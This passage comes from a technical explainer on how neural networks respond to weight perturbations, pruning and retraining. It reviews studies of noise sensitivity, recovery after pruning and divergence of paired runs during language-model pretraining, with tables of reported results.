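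A simple example is a network with two weights, 1 and 0.1, whose loss has zero slope and no interaction between the weights. At an early checkpoint, the loss has a curvature of 1 along each weight. Later, the curvature along one of them rises to 3. The table shows the factor by which this increases the expected rise in loss.

| Curvature that rises from 1 to 3 | Gaussian noise | Random zeroing | Pruning the smaller weight |
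|---|---|---|---|
| That of the larger weight | 2 times | 3 times | No change |
| That of the smaller weight | 2 times | 1.02 times | 3 times |

Gaussian noise gives the same result in both cases because its effect depends only on the total curvature. The effect of random zeroing depends mainly on the curvature of large weights, and the effect of magnitude pruning depends only on the curvature of the weights it removes. Results from a noise test therefore can't be used to predict the effect of deletion.

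Longer training could also leave more weights close to zero, which would make magnitude pruning safer even as noise became more harmful. Researchers could test this by applying all three perturbations to the public SmolLM3 checkpoints. That model's training has a long phase of constant learning rate, which separates the effect of more data from the effect of learning-rate decay.

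## When training continues after the damage

A network that keeps training after damage may end up much better or much worse than a test right after the damage suggests. Training can repair a network that pruning has ruined, and it can amplify a change that was too small to matter at first.

It also helps to ask separately whether the damaged network ends up performing as well as the undamaged one would have, and whether it gives the same answers.

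### Repair and amplification

Suppose two copies of a network differ by δ in one weight, and both continue training by plain gradient descent on the same data. If the loss has curvature h along that weight, the two slopes differ by hδ. With a learning rate of η, one step changes the gap between the copies from δ to

(1 − ηh)δ

This is the factor that sets the edge of stability. The table starts with a gap of 0.001 and uses η = 0.1.

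| Curvature h | Factor per step | Gap after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0.117 |

In all three rows, curvature immediately changes the loss by at most 0.0000025 (½hδ²), so a test at the start would show no damage. A network in the middle of training can have negative curvature because it isn't at a minimum of the loss.

Pruning is different because engineers usually hold the deleted weights at zero while they retrain the others. Retraining may still be able to adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the deletion, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does.

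### Retraining a pruned network

*Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) reports that the better penalty to use in training depends on whether accuracy is measured right after magnitude pruning or after retraining. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights (L1) pushes more of them close to zero, so accuracy is better right after pruning, but a penalty on their squares (L2) gives better accuracy after retraining.

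Retraining lets magnitude pruning reach a higher sparsity before performance drops. It can also make the rule for choosing which weights to remove less important. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) pruned language models to the 2:4 pattern. It then adjusted the surviving weights one block of layers at a time so that each block's outputs matched the intact model's, which needed only 256 passages of text. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks before and after this repair.

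| Model | Magnitude, before | Magnitude, after | Wanda, before | Wanda, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.3% | 39.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.3% | 51.3% | 48.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 69.0% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The repair cut Wanda's lead over magnitude pruning from 18 points to less than one in the largest model, but did not reduce it in the smallest. Much of the immediate damage from magnitude pruning in large models is therefore easy to repair, although this repair is more limited than retraining the whole model. Adjusting each weight matrix separately usually worked less well, because small errors in individual matrices accumulated from layer to layer.

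In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it in various ways, and retrained what was left on 50 billion more. As a control, they trained each reduced design from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens. The intact model had a perplexity of 9.0.

| Method and what it removes | Right after pruning | After retraining | Control |
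|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, single weights | 11.9 | 8.44 | 10.47 |
| Wanda, single weights | 15.0 | 8.37 | 10.66 |
| FLAP, attention heads and units | 57.0 | 7.97 | 11.34 |
| Minitron-depth, whole layers | 364 | 9.41 | 10.77 |
| Minitron-width, units | 36,762 | 9.01 | 11.17 |

The last model was useless right after pruning, but after retraining it performed much better than its control. It must have kept something valuable from its first training that the test before retraining couldn't detect. Some retrained models outperformed the intact one, but they had also been trained on a quarter more text.

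Xu and colleagues conclude that perplexity right after pruning is a poor predictor of final quality. It does poorly predict the size of the differences between models, since retraining shrank a perplexity gap between two of them from more than 36,000 to less than one. It predicts their order better, with a correlation of 0.67 between the rankings before and after retraining across all eight variants tested.

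The advantage of starting from a pruned model also shrank with more training. When the control for Minitron-width was trained on all 250 billion tokens, it reached 8.69 and beat the pruned model. The control for Wanda reached 8.57, still slightly worse than the pruned model's 8.37.

The method of retraining also affects how well a network recovers. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) compares ordinary fine-tuning, which continues at the low learning rate from the end of training, with two alternatives. One resets the surviving weights to their values at an earlier point and trains again from there. The other keeps the final weights but repeats the earlier, higher learning rates. Both gave better results than fine-tuning, so a network that recovers poorly may just need a different learning rate.

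Lighter pruning doesn't always lead to a better final model. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, a coding model with 1.5 billion weights did better after fine-tuning when it had lost 10% or 15% of its neurons than when it had lost 5%. The result comes from one model, and the difference may be due to chance.

### Larger drops, better final accuracy

Pruning can also happen during the original training. Bartoldson and colleagues repeatedly removed whole filters from the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18 while training them on CIFAR-10. They defined the instability of a pruning step as the share of test accuracy immediately lost. For example, a drop from 80% to 60% is an instability of 0.25. Stability is one minus instability.

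Networks that suffered larger immediate drops tended to finish with higher accuracy. The correlation between average stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Removing the filters with the largest values did more immediate harm than removing the smallest, but could produce a better network in the end. These are the results for ResNet18:

| Filters removed | Share of all weights removed | Average stability | Final accuracy |
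|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, in small steps | 46% | 99.96% | 87.65% |
| Smallest, in large steps | 46% | 99.47% | 87.72% |
| Largest, in large steps | 46% | 98.90% | 88.03% |
| Smallest, in large steps | 59% | 98.91% | 87.95% |
| Largest, in large steps | 59% | 98.14% | 87.48% |

The two best results had almost the same stability, although they came from removing opposite kinds of filter. Pruning that was less stable than in these two cases made the network worse. The benefit therefore depends on moderate damage and enough training afterwards to recover from it.

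The gains are also small, and Bartoldson and colleagues chose conditions that would make them easier to see, such as training without altered copies of the images. With a more standard training method, pruning raised ResNet18's accuracy only after they switched to a gentler pruning schedule, and then only from 94.35% to 94.41%.

Temporary damage can improve accuracy even though the network keeps all its weights, so the benefit can't come from a smaller network having less capacity to memorise its training data. Setting filters in VGG11 to zero for fifty training batches and then letting them learn again gave almost the same final accuracy as removing them permanently, though a single batch wasn't enough. Gaussian noise with the same variance as the weights also improved accuracy if it lasted for 1,105 batches, or nearly three passes through the data.

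Bartoldson and colleagues argue that pruning works like other noise in training, such as dropout, because the remaining filters have to learn to work without the pruned ones. They also found that less stable pruning led to a smaller Hessian trace at the end of training. This fits their argument, but it is weaker evidence than the temporary zeroing because the trace depends on how the weights are scaled.

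### Noise in the first steps of training

In an earlier experiment, *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) changed a network's weights near the start of training and measured its accuracy at the end. Most of the work used ResNet-20, a small image classifier that trains for about 64,000 steps. The paper tested sparse versions of ResNet-20 because they show the effects of a bad starting point more clearly than the full network.

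To make a sparse version, they trained the full network to the end, deleted the smallest 20% of its weights, and reset the others to their values at an early step. They repeated this until few weights remained. Then they changed the weights at that early step and trained the sparse network to the end.

At step 500, the network tolerated Gaussian noise of about 0.5 to 1 times the standard deviation of each layer's initial weights. With stronger noise, it did no better than if it had gone back to its initial weights. At step 2,000, noise of 1 times the initial standard deviation did little harm, and some benefit of the earlier training survived even at 2 times. Noise this strong is roughly as large as the weights, so the later training must have repaired a great deal of damage.

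Some changes did more harm than expected from their size. Frankle and colleagues combined weight signs from one point in training with weight magnitudes from another, and also shuffled weights of the same sign within each filter.

| Change at step 500 | Standard deviation of the change | Final accuracy compared with going back to the initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Initial signs, magnitudes from step 500 | 0.033 | Clearly better |
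| Signs from step 500, initial magnitudes | 0.042 | No better |
| Shuffling within filters, same sign only | 0.049 | Better |
| Shuffling within layers | 0.143 | No better |

The second change was smaller than the third but did more harm. Across all the changes, including the noise, the size of the change had a correlation of −0.67 with final accuracy at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000, so size accounts for about half of the variation in final accuracy.

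These results concern final accuracy, but a network can recover its accuracy and still settle in a different low-loss region than it would have without the damage. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a ResNet-20 network, changed one slightly, and trained both with the same data and random choices. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises in the middle, the copies have settled in different low-loss regions.

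Changing a single weight at the very start was enough to cause this. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through training it took a change of about 10% of the size of the initial weights to cause it. This fits earlier work, cited by Frankle and colleagues, which observed that the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues at the start of training but soon loses them. However, the gap between the copies didn't grow exponentially, so the formula (1 − ηh)δ doesn't describe the whole process.

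More training doesn't always make the outcome more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT language models from three pretraining checkpoints. On two of five tasks, copies that started from the last checkpoint ended up furthest apart by this measure. They also found cases in OLMo, a larger model, where longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. These results may be related to the growth of immediate sensitivity to noise during pretraining, but these tests measure what happens after further training.

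### A tiny change in language-model pretraining

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how small changes grow during pretraining. They trained a language model with 76.8 million weights on web text for 5,000 steps. At ten checkpoints, they copied the model, moved the copy's weights slightly in a random direction, and continued training both models on the same batches. The main tests used a relative perturbation size of 10⁻⁵, about a thousand times smaller than the noise in the pretraining tests by Watts and colleagues.

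The same small change at step 2,000 altered 35.7% of top-1 predictions after 200 more steps. It also changed 16.2% of answers on three multiple-choice benchmarks, and only 0.8% of generated texts stayed identical. The average loss hardly moved. At step 4,000 the model was far more stable:

| Measure | Change at step 2,000 | Change at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance between updates after 200 steps | 0.960 | 0.039 |
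| Relative distance between weights after 1,000 steps | 0.39–0.40 | below 0.015 |
| Top-1 disagreement after 1,000 steps | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Identical generated texts after 1,000 steps | 0% | 75% |

An update here is the direction in which the optimiser moves the weights at one step. The updates in the first column are 0.96 apart, which means an angle of about 57° between them. Two unrelated updates of equal length would be √2, or about 1.41, apart, so Liu and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe these updates as nearly independent. Training the two copies on batches in a different order raised the distance to about 1.43. The random data order in ordinary training therefore separates two runs more than this perturbation does.

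The two copies were about equally good, so neither was the damaged one in any useful sense. On a sample of 200 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they gave different answers to 28 but both scored 56.0%. Each question has two options, so exactly one copy was right whenever they disagreed, and each must have been right on 14 of the 28.

A score of 56% is also barely better than guessing. The model was small and had little training, so it probably had many near-ties that a slight shift could reverse. Near-ties aren't the whole explanation, because the probabilities themselves had moved considerably, with a symmetric KL divergence of 0.32 between the copies.

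### The optimiser's memory

The weights alone don't determine a model's next training step. The optimiser, AdamW, also keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average gradient g, and v, the average squared gradient. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, it does the following:

- m becomes β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v becomes β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- the update is u = m/(√v + ε)
- w becomes (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

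The constants β₁ and β₂ set how long past gradients affect the averages, λ gradually shrinks the weights, and ε prevents division by zero. A small difference in the weights changes the gradient, which changes m and v and therefore the next update to the weights.

Dividing by √v can make this feedback strong. If the gradient for a weight is typically 1, changing it by 0.0001 changes the update by only about 0.0001, ignoring the averaging over steps. If the gradient is typically 0.0001, the same change alters the update by about 1.

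Liu and colleagues therefore also changed only m or only v, which hold the optimiser's memory, by a relative size of 10⁻⁵. After 200 steps, the average distance between updates across the ten checkpoints was 0.505 for a change in the weights, 0.507 for m and 0.529 for v. So two checkpoints with identical weights can develop differently because of the optimiser's memory, and testing only the weights would not reveal this.

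Raising the size of the initial change from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ hardly affected how far apart the weights ended up when the change was in the weights or in m. By contrast, if the network were tested immediately after the change, the second-order approximation would predict a 10,000-fold increase in the damage. When the change was in v, the distance between the weights rose from 0.113 to 0.818, possibly because random changes can reduce very small values of v to zero, which makes the next updates to those weights much larger.

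### What the sensitivity score predicts

To find sensitive checkpoints without running pairs, Liu and colleagues calculated a score from the derivatives of the AdamW step. The calculation starts with a tiny random change in the weights and follows it for three steps on one batch, rescaling it after each. It measures the size of the difference as

√(A² + B² + C²)

where A is the change in the weights relative to their size, B is the change in the update relative to its size, and C is the fractional change in √v. Each layer's weight matrices count equally, whatever their size. The score is the logarithm of the size after the last step, divided by three. It ranged from 0.163 at step 4,000 to 1.116 at step 2,000, which corresponds to growth in the last step of about 1.6 times and 28 times.

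The contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring checkpoints appeared in all three training runs, which started from different random seeds:

| Seed | Highest-scoring step | Lowest-scoring step | Distance between updates, high | Distance between updates, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.960 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 0.957 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 0.236 | 0.022 |

But the learning rate may explain most of this. It peaked at step 1,000 and then fell. According to the published schedule, it was about 3.7 times higher at step 2,000 than at step 4,000. Every low-scoring checkpoint came late, and the weakest of the three high responses came at step 3,500, when the rate was already well below its peak. In the first run, the final distance between updates correlated at 0.984 with the learning rate but only 0.640 with the score.

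Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the score further. Across seeds, adding it to simple measures such as the learning rate and the size of the update slightly improved some predictions and worsened others. They also paired checkpoints from the same step that had nearly the same learning rate and loss. The higher-scoring checkpoint in each pair typically had no more top-1 disagreement than the other. The sensitive period is real, but there is little evidence that the score identifies it better than the learning rate does.

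A falling learning rate thus makes a language model more sensitive to noise when the effect is measured immediately, but gives a small difference in the weights less opportunity to grow when training continues.

### A larger model and the cost of stability

The effect was much weaker in OLMo-1B, which Liu and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps. Top-1 disagreement was 2.27% after 200 steps and 2.30% after 1,000, and about two-thirds of generated texts stayed identical. Between 0.2% and 1.5% of benchmark answers changed.

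Model size is only one possible reason. OLMo-1B had already finished pretraining, and its peak learning rate in this test was 40 times lower than the small model's. The OLMo figures also seem to be averages over several checkpoints, while the 35.7% comes from the small model's most sensitive one. The experiment shows that small changes can still alter some answers in a larger model, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect would be during the main part of pretraining.

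Liu and colleagues also tried to stop the paired runs from diverging. They trained the small model again and, during the periods that had scored highest in the first run, lowered AdamW's learning rate, gave past gradients less weight, slowed changes in v and limited the size of each update. Top-1 disagreement after a change at step 2,000 fell from 35.7% to 0.83%, and the share of identical texts rose from 0.8% to 88.3%.

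The method raised validation loss from 3.92 to 4.03. They call this increase small, but it corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 50 to 56. A stronger version of the method kept the updates even closer and raised the loss to 4.14. Some of the stability comes from learning less, since two copies that change little during training cannot drift far apart.

Choosing the periods by gradient size worked almost as well as choosing them by the score. With the same overall restraint, it gave a top-1 disagreement of 0.76% and a loss of 4.03, although fewer generated texts stayed identical.
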